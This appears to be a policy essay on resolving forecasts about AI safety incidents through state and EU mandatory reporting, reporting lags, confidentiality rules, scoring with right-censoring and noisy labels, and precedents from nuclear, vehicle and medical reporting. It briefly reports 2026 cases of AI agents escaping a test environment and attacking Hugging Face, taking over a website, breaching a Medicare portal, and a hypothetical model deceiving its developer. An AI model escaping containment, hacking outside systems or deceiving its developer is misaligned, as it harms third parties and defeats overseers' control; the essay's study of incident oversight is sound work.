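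Even officials may be unable to read some reports. The need-to-know rule in California and Illinois applies to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". It appears beside the provision on risk summaries and may cover only those, but the wording could also include incident reports about models in internal use. Those would include reports of most escapes from test environments. Officials would then need a work-related reason to read them, and a forecasting tournament might not count as one.

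Cal OES would find it harder to show the reports to a trusted outsider, because it may send them only to people in government. Under California's general records law, an agency that shows an exempt record to one member of the public also usually loses the right to withhold it from others. An independent resolver would probably have to work for the state or rely on an official's summary.

#### A yes-or-no answer

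A resolver could ask the agency a single question without needing access to any documents. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California has already answered one such question in public, about whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable. But that was a legal judgement about a publicly known event. Asking whether a named company has filed any report this year is much more sensitive, because the answer could reveal an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. The law requires anonymity only in the annual report, but agency lawyers may well think that naming a company elsewhere would defeat the purpose of that anonymity.

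If an agency says "no" when it has no report but declines to comment when it has one, people will soon learn to read "no comment" as "yes". To avoid this, the agency would have to answer every question about whether it has a report, or none. Until it adopts a consistent policy, the resolution rules should void a question when the agency refuses to answer, because recording a "no" would reward developers for the agency's silence.

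#### The developer's consent

The exemptions apply to records the government holds, and none of the three reporting sections stops a developer from publishing its own report. A developer can therefore give a copy to the resolver or agree that the agency may confirm its contents. This is the easiest route to reconcile with the law, and the only one that reliably settles questions about a single company without an official's help.

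When a developer makes a forecast, it should commit to release any relevant filing or to state in writing that it made none. If it waits until after the event to decide, it can publish the reports that support its forecasts and keep back the rest. A whistleblower or a court case could expose a false statement, whereas silence would be easy to excuse. The resolver should also ask the agency to confirm that a released copy matches the one on file, because the developer could otherwise shorten it.

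Few companies are likely to offer this without being asked. CalMatters reported at the end of 2025 that Bommasani's group had found that only three of 13 AI companies regularly carried out incident reports. A tournament organiser could make the commitment a condition of entry, though the companies with the most to hide would be the most likely to stay away.

#### Passing reports to legislators

California and Illinois allow their attorneys general and emergency agencies to send incident reports to the legislature, but only after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. According to CalMatters, legislators' copies may still have redactions to hide what companies call trade secrets. New York's office may send reports to other government bodies, and those copies remain exempt from records requests.

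California's exemption is less clear about copies held by legislators. It refers to the California Public Records Act, but a different statute covers requests for the Legislature's own records. Those copies might therefore be easier to obtain, although that statute has its own exemptions.

Sending a report to legislators doesn't publish it, so a resolver would still need one of them to speak publicly about it. Public hearings are probably the best opportunity. Cal OES's statement about Hugging Face came at one, and a legislator could ask an official how many reports the agency had received and from how many companies. Asking is lawful and takes little effort, but forecasters can't count on it, because it depends on which incidents interest politicians at the time.

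### Documents that may become public later

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The audit must check compliance with the section of the act on safety frameworks and the internal-use summaries. Incident reporting is in another section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer filed every report it owed. An incident could still appear in the audit if the developer didn't follow its own procedure for handling it. Developers must describe what kind of information they redacted and why, as far as secrecy allows, so a resolver can at least see that something is missing.

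New York's office could also use its rulemaking powers to require additional publication, and Pozza and colleagues quote the statute's mention of "post-critical safety incident information" as an example. A rule requiring developers to publish a short notice after each incident, with the date and legal category, would settle questions about single companies. The office hasn't used this power yet. Its annual report must not compromise trade secrets or security, which suggests that the office would allow redactions in these notices too.

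In California the debate is mostly about what information the state receives. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led by Scott Singer, treats the triage of incident information as one of the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. It urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence while letting government bodies verify companies' claims. One of its writers, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES. If the agency verifies companies' accounts, a yes-or-no answer from it would be more useful to a resolver than one that only repeats what the company filed.

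The governor's November proposals would expand incident reporting, and GovAI wants reports to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Both changes would bring more of the events people forecast into the agencies' files, but the exemptions would still apply to the new reports unless legislators changed them too. GovAI also proposes independent investigations of serious incidents and rules on what data developers must preserve. These might let a resolver later settle a question that the agency refuses to answer in 2027, provided the logs survive and somebody outside the company has examined them.

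## Setting the dates: how long a report takes to reach the public

Between the last day on which a forecast event can happen and the day on which the resolver settles the question, there has to be enough time for news of a late event to arrive. The *reporting lag* is the time between an event and the moment the resolver can learn of it, and a mandatory report passes through six stages in that time:

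1. The event happens.
2. The developer detects it.
3. The developer decides that it qualifies as a reportable incident.
4. The developer files a report.
5. The agency reviews the report.
6. The agency publishes something about it.

The three state laws set a deadline for filing and an annual date for publication, but no deadline for detection, the developer's decision or the agency's review. The total time from incident to publication therefore has no upper limit.

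### What starts each filing deadline

The filing deadlines are short, but they all start when the company learns something, so the time from event to filing can be longer than the deadline. The state deadlines below come from the statutes, in the copies held by AGORA, the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly. The deadlines for high-risk systems come from the European Commission's *Article 73* page, which includes the Digital Omnibus amendments.

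| Rule | Time allowed | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the critical safety incident |
| New York | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| Illinois | 72 hours | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| All three states, imminent danger | 24 hours | The developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
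| EU Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 2 days for widespread infringements and infrastructure disruption, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident |
| EU Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) | 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest | The company becomes aware that its model was involved |

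Even an official summary can misstate when the reporting deadline starts. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in its analysis of SB 53 that developers must report within 15 days of the incident, but the statute counts from discovery. A resolver who relied on the analysis could record a "no" weeks before the developer had to file a report.

New York's law starts the 72-hour reporting period either when a developer formally determines that an incident occurred or when it has facts that support a reasonable belief that one did. The law doesn't specify which date governs if the two differ. A developer will nearly always have those facts first, so the safer reading is that the 72 hours start then.

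The 24-hour rule is of limited use to a resolver because the developer may send the notice to the police instead of the agency that collects incident reports. The developer probably has to file the ordinary report as well, but the first notice could remain in a police file that no annual report covers.

#### The EU's deadlines

Article 73 requires a provider to report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The limits in the table are the latest dates allowed. They can start when the deployer, the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident, so the limit for a company that sold software to a hospital might start when the hospital learns of the incident. The article sets no deadline for completing an incomplete first report. These limits will matter little until the postponed high-risk rules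 start to apply in December 2027.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), from a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, explains that the reporting period under the Code begins only when the company learns that its model was involved. If engineers trace a power cut to a model three weeks after it happens, the two-day reporting period begins then, even if everyone knew about the power cut on the first day.

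The Code also sets deadlines for later reports. According to the Future of Life Institute, a signatory must send updates every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Act requires only that a company that hasn't signed report "without undue delay", so a resolver has no fixed date to use.

### An incident on 20 December 2026

Suppose a model deceives its developer on 20 December 2026 in a way that meets every element of California's definition. The developer finds the evidence on 5 February 2027 and accepts the same day that the incident qualifies.

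| Stage | Date | Days since the event | Legal limit on the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 20 December 2026 | 0 | |
| Detection and decision | 5 February 2027 | 47 | None |
| Filing | By 20 February 2027 | 62 | 15 days from discovery |
| Review by Cal OES | Any time in 2027 | Up to 376 | None |
| Publication | 1 January 2028 | 377 | Annual due date |

Nobody knew about the incident when the 1 January 2027 report was due, so it can first appear in the next one. Of the 377 days, 315 come after the developer has filed. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would move the filing 12 days earlier but would not change the publication date, so stricter filing deadlines help officials far more than they help a resolver who relies on the annual report.

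The total also changes abruptly around the turn of the year. If the developer had noticed the deception at once and filed that day, and Cal OES had reviewed the report in time, the incident could have appeared after only 12 days. If Cal OES didn't finish its review until 2028, the incident would first appear in the report due on 1 January 2029, 743 days after the event. The law doesn't set a cut-off date for including incidents in each report. An agency with a 1 January deadline may well stop adding incidents in the autumn, and a resolver won't know when it stopped unless the report gives the date.

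The other states wouldn't be faster, since New York's first annual report is also due on 1 January 2028 and Illinois's is due a year later. Neither law makes clear whether developers must report an incident that happened before 1 January 2027 if they learned about it after that date.

In the EU, if the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach and the developer had signed the Code, the developer would have to send its first report by 10 February 2027. If it finished dealing with the breach on 30 April, its final report would be due by 29 June, 191 days after the event. The AI Office would learn far more than Cal OES, and sooner, but it has no duty to publish any of it.

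### How long the public waited in 2026

None of the 2026 incidents had to wait for an annual report to become public, but the delays were still long.

| Incident | First date | When it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from OpenAI's test environment and attack on Hugging Face | May (irregular agent activity that OpenAI detected) | 21 July, when OpenAI identified its models | 7 to 12 weeks |
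| Takeover of a German website by OpenAI agents | May | Early September, through Reuters | 3 to 4 months |
| Alleged attack on RubyGems by OpenAI agents | May | September, through independent researchers | 3 to 5 months |
| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent | June | September, when the Australian government was told | 2 to 4 months |

The Medicare dates are from Information Age, an Australian technology publication. They mark when the government learned of the breach, so the public may have learned of it later.

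The Hugging Face figure depends on which event a forecast names. The attack became public within weeks, and the longer delay applies only if the activity in May was part of the same chain of events. Outsiders can't easily settle whether it was. Mission Local reports that the outside investigators agreed not to examine whether OpenAI acted properly on what it knew and when. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, called this "an open question". Every deadline in the first table runs from what the company knew, so if outsiders can't establish the date of discovery, they can't tell whether a report was late.

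These delays may be a poor guide to later ones. The Commission couldn't enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), and companies may disclose sooner now that it can. But the table leaves out the slowest cases because they aren't public yet. An incident from May 2026 that takes nine months to surface won't be public until February 2027, so any average taken in December 2026 is too low.

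### What goes wrong when a question closes early

Suppose a question had asked whether OpenAI's agents would take over an outside organisation's website by 31 May 2026. A resolver who looked for evidence in June, July or August would not yet have found any about the German website and would have recorded a "no". Even a 90-day wait, ending on 29 August, would have missed the Reuters story by about a week.

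The Manifold market on AI escaping control has no waiting period after the year ends, so an incident on 20 December would have 11 days to become public.

Closing early also changes which forecast scores best. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening within the year, and half of such events become public before the question closes. The question then resolves "yes" 10% of the time. A forecaster who states the true 20% expects a Brier score of 0.10, while one who states 10% expects 0.09. Lower scores are better, so forecasters score better by understating the risk, which a developer forecasting its own incidents would want to do anyway.

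A scorer can make the opposite mistake by scoring only the questions that have already settled. A "yes" can settle as soon as evidence appears, but a "no" can't settle until the deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 10% chance, and ten of them happen, as forecast. If the scorer publishes an average halfway through the year, the only settled questions will be a few that resolved "yes", and the forecaster's average score will be 0.81. Once all 100 settle, it will be 0.09.

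### Right-censoring

Statisticians call an observation *right-censored* when data collection ends before the outcome is known. If a patient is still alive when a medical trial ends, the researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long. Excluding the patient would bias the results towards people who died early.

In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, work out how to score forecasts of when something will happen if the window closes at a fixed time. One of their examples is a system that forecasts when a river will reach flood level, up to 168 hours ahead. If the river hasn't flooded by then, the scorer knows only that the time to flooding is longer than 168 hours.

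Forecasts that give a full set of probabilities can still be scored properly, provided the scorer counts only the part of the forecast inside the window. One suitable score adds up

(F(s) − o(s))²

over every time s until the window closes. F(s) is the forecast probability that the event will have happened by time s, and o(s) is 1 if it has happened by then and 0 if it hasn't. This is a Brier score at each moment, so a forecaster still expects the best result by stating honest probabilities.

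In a simplified version for incidents, a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the first public report of a certain kind of escape will appear by the end of March, 20% by the end of June, 30% by the end of September and 40% by the end of December. If no report appears by then, the four Brier scores are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16, an average of 0.075, whatever happens later. If one appears in August, they are 0.01, 0.04, 0.49 and 0.36, an average of 0.225.

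Forecasts of the median time, or of a range between two percentiles, can be scored in a similar way, but forecasts of the average time can't, because the average depends on what happens after the window closes. Two forecasters might agree on every probability up to December, while one expects late events to take two years and the other ten. Their averages would differ greatly, and nothing observed by December could show who was right. A question writer should therefore ask for probabilities by fixed dates, or for a median, and not for an average date.

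Taggart and colleagues' method assumes that when the window closes, the scorer knows whether the event has happened yet. A river gauge can provide that knowledge, but incident reports can't, because an escape in November may still be secret in December. Their results therefore apply to forecasts of when a *report* will become public, which anyone can observe, but not to forecasts of when the *incident* will happen. The paper also leaves out closing times that vary at random from case to case, which are closer to the uneven delays of detection and review.

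### Choosing the dates

The simplest remedy is a *grace period*, a fixed time after the last day on which the event can happen, during which the resolver still accepts evidence. A question can settle as "yes" at any point but as "no" only when the period ends. For questions that rely on public evidence, the 2026 delays suggest a grace period of about six months, which would have covered all four incidents in the table. That may still be too short, since the slowest cases aren't in the table.

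A grace period works badly with the annual state reports. Their totals don't match calendar years, so the resolver can't find out which year an incident belongs to by waiting longer. The resolver would need the agency to break the total down by incident date, or the developer to release its own filing, which has to include the date.

Long waits also make scores less useful. With a six-month grace period, a forecast about the coming year gets its final score 18 months after the forecaster made it, and by then the developer has probably replaced the models. The problem is worse for short forecasts, such as those from Abaluck's systems, which would estimate risks over periods as short as one month. The six-month wait would then be six times as long as the forecast period.

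With *provisional resolution*, the resolver announces an answer when the question closes and confirms or changes it on a final date fixed in advance. Forecasters get early feedback, and the resolver can correct a "no" if a qualifying report becomes public after the question closes. A "yes" can change too, because the states let developers amend their reports and a company may file in the EU on suspicion alone. Provisional resolution suits a published table of scores much better than a prediction market, which would have to recover money it had already paid out if the answer changed. After a few rounds, the resolver will also know how often provisional answers change and can set later grace periods accordingly.

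The third option is to ask about the report instead of the event, for example "Will Cal OES's report due on 1 January 2028 cover at least one critical safety incident?" The lag is then part of the forecast, and a late discovery can't make the answer wrong. The question still needs a cutoff date on which the resolver voids it if no report has appeared. California's register of agency reports lists each report's due date and filing date, so a resolver can check whether the report arrived in time.

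A drawback is that the forecast becomes partly about when developers file their reports. A developer that discovers an incident on 18 December 2027 has until 2 January 2028 to file in California. It can lawfully file too late for the 1 January 2028 report, and the incident would then first appear on 1 January 2029. New York's 72-hour deadline allows such a delay only for incidents discovered in the last few days of December, so a question about New York's report gives a developer less room to choose the year in which its incident counts.

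## What older mandatory reporting systems have published

For decades, regulators have required companies in other industries to report accidents, so a resolver can see what those systems publish before relying on AI incident reports. For an outsider to score a forecast from the published record alone, the record has to name the company, define events consistently, appear in time to settle the forecast and omit few events.

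Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and healthcare. Eight of the nine have systems that go beyond independent databases, and regulators usually run the mandatory ones. Public access to the reports varies widely.

### Nuclear reactors

Operators of US reactors must report some events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) twice, first by phone within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event, and then in a written *licensee event report* within 60 days. The NRC posts the phone notifications online, with the operator's name, in its *Event Notification Reports* archive, which goes back to 1999.

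Nuclear plant operators mostly report things they can observe, such as the emergency shutdown of a running reactor. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) made these reports more uniform by listing the safety systems whose activation an operator must report. Most commenters, nearly all of them plant operators, wanted each plant to use the systems that its own safety analysis designated. The NRC refused because those designations were inconsistent. Several plants left out their emergency diesel generators, which are very important to safety, while most included ventilation systems that matter much less. The state AI laws give developers the kind of discretion the operators wanted.

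The written reports usually arrive just before the deadline. These are the first seven in the appendix to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025).

| Reactor | Event | Written report | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden 2 | 20 November 2023 | 19 January 2024 | 60 |
| South Texas 1 | 23 January 2024 | 1 April 2024 | 69 |
| Hatch 2 | 18 December 2023 | 14 February 2024 | 58 |
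| Cooper | 27 August 2022 | 4 March 2024 | 555 |
| Waterford | 21 March 2024 | 16 May 2024 | 56 |
| Watts Bar 2 | 13 May 2024 | 11 July 2024 | 59 |
| Hatch 1 | 8 May 2024 | 3 July 2024 | 56 |

At Cooper, staff found oil leaking from a pump on the day of the event and had repaired it by 1 September 2022, but the report came 18 months later. eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, which covers plants licensed under the newest rules, counts the 60 days from discovery of the event. Cooper's operator presumably realised only much later that the event had to be reported. So even after 40 years of reporting, a company's decision about what is reportable can take longer than any other stage.

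Operators can also withdraw reports. Dresden's operator withdrew its report after a contractor concluded that air trapped in a pipe would not have stopped the emergency cooling system from working. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for December 18, 2025* (2025) shows a similar withdrawal by an Arkansas company that handles radioactive material, about seven weeks after the first notification. The NRC left the entry online under a notice of retraction, so a resolver can correct an earlier "yes".

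#### From reports to probabilities

NRC staff read every written report and estimate how close the problem came to damaging a reactor's core. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two calculations. For an event such as a loss of outside power, the staff estimate the probability that it would have led to core damage, given whatever else had failed. For broken equipment, they estimate how much the probability of core damage rose while the equipment was out of service. Broken equipment counts as a precursor if that increase was at least one in a million. An event counts if its probability of core damage was at least one in a million or a figure specific to the plant, whichever is higher.

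Operators filed 165 written reports in 2024, according to Hunter, and NRC staff screened out 141 of them. Eight of the other 24 led to nine precursors, because one diesel generator failure at Susquehanna affected two reactors and the programme counts each reactor separately. Inspectors found a tenth precursor, a failed generator at Waterford for which the operator had filed no written report. The Waterford case shows why the NRC stations inspectors at plants as well as reading operators' reports. However, one missing report among ten precursors is too little to establish a reporting rate, and the rules may not have required a report for that failure.

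Because the thresholds are plant-specific, a riskier event may not count as a precursor when a less risky one does. A transformer fire at Waterford in March 2024 had a 6-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage, but it wasn't a precursor because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million. A loss of outside power at South Texas 1 in July had a 4-in-a-million chance and was a precursor. An outsider can apply these thresholds because the NRC publishes them, but a forecaster who expects only the riskier event to count would get both wrong.

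The more useful precedent is that operators report a failure before the regulator estimates the risk. The deception category in the state AI laws reverses this order. AI regulators could not yet copy the NRC's calculation, because there is no accepted model of how an escape leads to mass deaths, but they could still require the reports first.

#### Scoring forecasts against the precursor counts

Suppose a question had asked whether at least ten precursors would occur at US reactors in 2024. Hunter's report in April 2025 listed exactly ten, but the findings for two of them were preliminary, and a downgrade of either would change the answer to "no". Earlier results have changed in this way or come close. The report for 2023 listed two precursors at the Sequoyah plant based on a preliminary inspection finding. The NRC later dropped the finding after deciding that the operator's performance had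 not been deficient, and the two stayed on the list only because the staff ran a separate risk analysis. Another 2023 event, at the Farley plant, had no result yet when that report came out and was later found not to be a precursor. A question about the count therefore has to name the edition of the report that settles it.

Publication is also slow. The NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on 16 June 2026, more than 16 months after any event in January 2025. Precursors can appear sooner in the public database, but only after staff have finished their analysis.

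Despite these delays, the nuclear record is far better for scoring than any record AI is likely to have soon. The United States has roughly 95 operating reactors, so asking whether each will have a precursor next year gives about 95 questions, of which around 7% resolve "yes". With perhaps ten AI developers covered by the state laws, the same approach gives about ten questions a year.

Good scores on those questions would still provide little information about the chance of a disaster. The programme identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Someone could forecast the yearly count very well without anticipating either of those two. A count of AI escapes would have the same problem if it didn't distinguish a model that looked around and stopped from one that broke into a bank.

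Annual reports can also miss events. A radiation event at an imaging company in Quincy, Massachusetts, happened in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, but the NRC's contractor recognised only on 28 January 2026 that it was serious enough for the annual report to Congress. The staff had received no immediate notification, and the report for that fiscal year omitted the event. Cal OES will also report to legislators once a year, but it lacks the NRC's decades of experience in deciding which events to include.

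### Automated vehicles

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required named companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under set conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. About 110 manufacturers and operators have to report.

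A crash involving either kind of system is reportable if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person. For automated driving systems, the order also covers crashes in which a vehicle was towed and many that caused only property damage. Companies must report serious crashes within five days. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the agency made the definition of a crash broad and objective so that companies would have few judgement calls to make.

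The duty to report a crash also starts earlier than California's duty, which begins when the developer discovers the incident. A company has "notice" of a crash as soon as it receives an allegation from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, even if it has not verified the facts.

NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,704 on Level 2 systems. It publishes them in downloadable files, updated monthly. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, each entry includes the company's name, the vehicle's make and model, the month of the crash and a description. The files don't give the exact day, so forecast questions should close at the end of a month. A company that learns of a minor crash on 1 July has until 15 August to report it, and the public might see the report in mid-September. The lag is about two and a half months, compared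 with a year or more for the state AI reports.

Of these systems, this one comes closest to what a resolver wants. A resolver can settle a question such as "Will Waymo report a fatal crash between January and June?" with a single download, unless a company's report arrives late.

#### What the crash files leave out

The files are much more complete for some companies than for others. Automated driving systems typically record a lot of data, so their operators usually learn of crashes quickly. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and some of the cars send the manufacturer little or no data. The manufacturer may then learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and may not learn that the system was on. NHTSA acknowledges that such crashes can be missing from the files and warns that a company may report more crashes just because it has better data.

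Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes. One receives data from its cars and reports 90, while the other relies on complaints and reports 30. A forecaster who correctly believed the two were equally safe would score worse than one who thought the first was three times as dangerous. AI developers differ in a similar way. One that runs its model on its own servers can search the logs, but one that releases the weights publicly has to wait for somebody to complain. The second developer's incident record could be both shorter and less reliable.

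The files also contain no mileage data, so they can settle questions about the number of crashes but not about crashes per mile. NHTSA told commenters that it did not design the programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions the company designed it for, and the narrative. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects most to redacting the narrative, because researchers often rely on it to learn what happened. The redactions do limited harm to forecasting. Companies can't hide that a crash killed someone, so questions about deaths can still be settled, though it may be impossible to settle a question about whether a car ran a red light before the crash.

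The first version of a report is often provisional because companies must file before they know all the facts. NHTSA expects to receive an update for about 9% of Level 2 reports and 4% of the five-day reports on automated driving systems. Companies have also confused the two kinds of system, and the agency has been working with them to correct the errors. A resolver should therefore use the latest version of each report and use the incident number that NHTSA assigns to match duplicates.

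### Medical devices

American and European regulators collect similar reports about medical devices, and the public sees far more of the American ones.

In the United States, medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), generally within 30 days of learning of them. The FDA places the reports in MAUDE, a public database searchable by manufacturer and product. MAUDE can be used to settle a forecast about whether anyone has reported a death involving a named device, but not one about whether the device caused the death, because a report doesn't establish the cause. The FDA also warns against calculating rates from the reports.

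Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers send incident reports to national authorities, which largely keep them confidential. The public mainly sees *field safety notices*, in which manufacturers warn customers about a problem or recall a product. A resolver in Europe could use these notices to settle whether a company took corrective action, but rarely how many patients were harmed first. If a manufacturer investigates an injury and finds nothing to correct, there may be no public record of the injury.

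The American system is more open, but not necessarily complete. In 1986, when hospitals had no duty to report, congressional auditors found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. By contrast, US aviation regulators received reports of 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Wei and Heim link that high rate to the number of people who can report. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had also filed. Wei and Heim also cite an emergency room study in which medical staff identified most new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers identified others. In AI, outside researchers similarly disclosed the RubyGems incident, which OpenAI had not reported.

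### Breaches of health data

The HITECH Act of 2009 requires US hospitals, insurers and their contractors to report a data breach that affects 500 or more people to the Department of Health and Human Services within 60 days of discovering it. The department publishes a list of these breaches, with the organisation's name, the date of the report, the type of breach and the number of people affected. The list grew by around 700 breaches a year in the early 2020s.

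The threshold of 500 people is much easier to apply than "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the organisation still makes one judgement. It need not report a breach if it concludes there was a low probability that anyone had compromised the data. Organisations report breaches below the threshold to the department once a year, and these do not appear on the list.

The first figures reported can be wrong. Hackers attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments, in February 2024. In July the company reported that 500 people were affected, a common placeholder. It raised the figure to 100 million in October and to about 190 million in January 2025. A resolver using the official list to decide whether the breach had affected more than 50 million people would have answered "no" in September and "yes" in November. AI developers will face the same problem in any report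 that estimates harm.

### When the rules change

The number of reports can fall sharply without any change in the industry's safety. The NRC's 2000 rule ended reports of several kinds of minor event, such as insignificant design problems and safety tests done slightly late. The NRC expected about 270 fewer written reports and 180 fewer phone notifications a year (*Regulatory Analysis*, 2000). The expected cut in written reports was larger than the total that operators filed in 2024. A forecaster who predicted in 1999 that reports would fall by 2002 would probably have scored well, even with no knowledge of reactors.

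The NRC made its estimate by checking which past reports the new rule would exclude. A resolver can use the same method to make a series comparable across a rule change, by recounting earlier years under the new rule, but only if the individual reports are public. Nobody outside Cal OES could recount California's anonymised totals after a change in the definition.

Since NHTSA's amended crash order took effect on 16 June 2025, companies no longer have to report some minor crashes involving automated driving systems in which the damage is $1,000 or less, and usually only one company reports each crash. NHTSA also changed its charts to sort crashes by the system that was on, rather than the system the vehicle was equipped with. It keeps the older data in a separate archive. A forecast question about a period that includes both sides of the change would combine counts made under different rules.

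The amendment also ended the requirement that companies file a report every month even when they had no crashes. Those reports were especially useful for resolving a question as "no". Now a company with no crashes looks the same as one that forgot to report. The AI laws don't require companies to report that they had no incidents either. Consumer Reports' *Transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticised the amendment for dropping some required reporting and doing little about under-reporting. It also cited a Reuters story that advisers to the incoming administration had recommended abolishing the programme, which would have left any open question without a source to settle it.

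A regulator can also stop enforcing a reporting rule without changing it. In February 2026, Pham (2026) told NRC staff in *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002* not to cite operators for failing to phone in five kinds of non-emergency event, including the activation of certain safety systems and the transport of a radioactively contaminated person to hospital. Pham cites orders to reduce the burden on energy producers and says that safety would not suffer. The memo was due to lapse on 23 November 2026, or earlier if new rules replaced the old ones. Any fall in phone notifications during that period could reflect the memo rather than better-run plants. Written reports are the safer source for that period because the memo doesn't cover them, although some events that operators phone in don't require a written report.

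For about two decades, the FDA let the makers of some devices file summaries that did not go into its public database, MAUDE. When it ended that programme in 2019, it released older data on more than five million reports. Before then, anyone who used MAUDE to settle forecasts about one of those devices would have unknowingly relied on a small part of the record.

Changes like these are likely in AI, because the state laws are new and the governor of California already wants to expand incident reporting.

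### Which systems the AI laws resemble

Of the older reporting systems, the EU's medical-device rules are the most similar to its AI rules. Both require companies to report serious incidents within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm, and under both, authorities keep most of what they receive confidential. The AI rules are less useful to forecasters because device makers must issue safety notices when they correct a problem. When the developer of a general-purpose model corrects one, the public may hear of it only if the company announces it.

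The law most similar to California's is the 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Both exempt companies' reports from public-records requests and provide for public reports with anonymised, aggregated information, quarterly under the federal law and annually in California. New York and Illinois have the same 72-hour deadline as the federal law. The federal law is a discouraging model for anyone resolving forecasts, because its definition of a reportable incident has stayed unsettled for so long.

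California's reports go to an emergency agency, Cal OES, while most of the older systems send theirs to a regulator. Wei and Heim find that companies and their staff may trust a non-regulator more, since it can't punish them. They also note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make the regulator look bad. Their best example is the aviation system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration, in which NASA can guarantee anonymity. But that system is voluntary, while California's attorney general can sue a large developer over a missing report, so Cal OES may gain less trust from its independence than NASA did.

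## Scoring when events go unreported or the forecaster files the report

Even long-established reporting systems miss some events, and companies sometimes report events that turn out not to qualify. Both errors distort the score of any forecast that a resolver settles by checking for a report. Waiting longer solves the problem of late reports, but it doesn't remove these errors. The distortion gets worse when the developer that made the forecast also decides whether to file.

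### What a report-based question measures

Two numbers describe how well reports track events. The *reporting rate*, s, is the probability that an event that happened produces a report. The *false-report rate*, u, is the probability that somebody files a report although no qualifying event happened. If the event itself has probability p, the probability of a report is

q = s·p + u·(1 − p).

Suppose a developer's model has a 20% chance of escaping its test environment next year, the developer would report half of such escapes, and there is a 2% chance of a false report if no escape happens. These numbers are assumed, because nobody has measured either reporting rate for AI incidents. The probability of a report is then q = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.116.

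If the question resolves "yes" whenever a report exists, forecasters get the best expected Brier score by forecasting the probability of a report, 11.6%, rather than the true probability of the event, 20%. The expected score is 0.103 for a forecast of 11.6% and 0.110 for a forecast of 20%, where lower is better. A forecast of 5% has an expected score of 0.107, so a forecaster who understates the risk by a factor of four does better than one who states it correctly.

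Under these assumptions, a forecaster who is certain that an escape will happen should state 50%, and one who is certain that it won't should state 2%.

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, found the same effect in AI agents that forecast whether they will complete a task. Some runs hit a step limit, so nobody learns whether the agent would have succeeded. If the scorer counts those runs as failures, the agent gets its best score by stating the probability of an observed success, which is lower than the probability of success. This is the formula above with u = 0.

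A question writer can avoid the mismatch by asking explicitly about the report. A reader who wants the probability of the event can then calculate it as p = (q − u)/(s − u), which here gives 0.096/0.48 = 0.20, but only if they know both s and u.

### Correcting the score when the error rates are known

If the resolver knows s and u, it can still ask about the event and change the score instead of the question. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues developed this method in *Learning with Noisy Labels* to train classifiers on data with some wrong labels. Liu and Chen (2018) applied it to forecasts in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*.

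Let A be the Brier score that a forecast would get if the event happened, and B the score if it didn't. For a 20% forecast, A is 0.64 and B is 0.04. The resolver sees only whether a report exists, so it needs a score R for "report" and a score N for "no report". It chooses them so that the forecast gets A on average when the event happened and B on average when it didn't:

s·R + (1 − s)·N = A

u·R + (1 − u)·N = B

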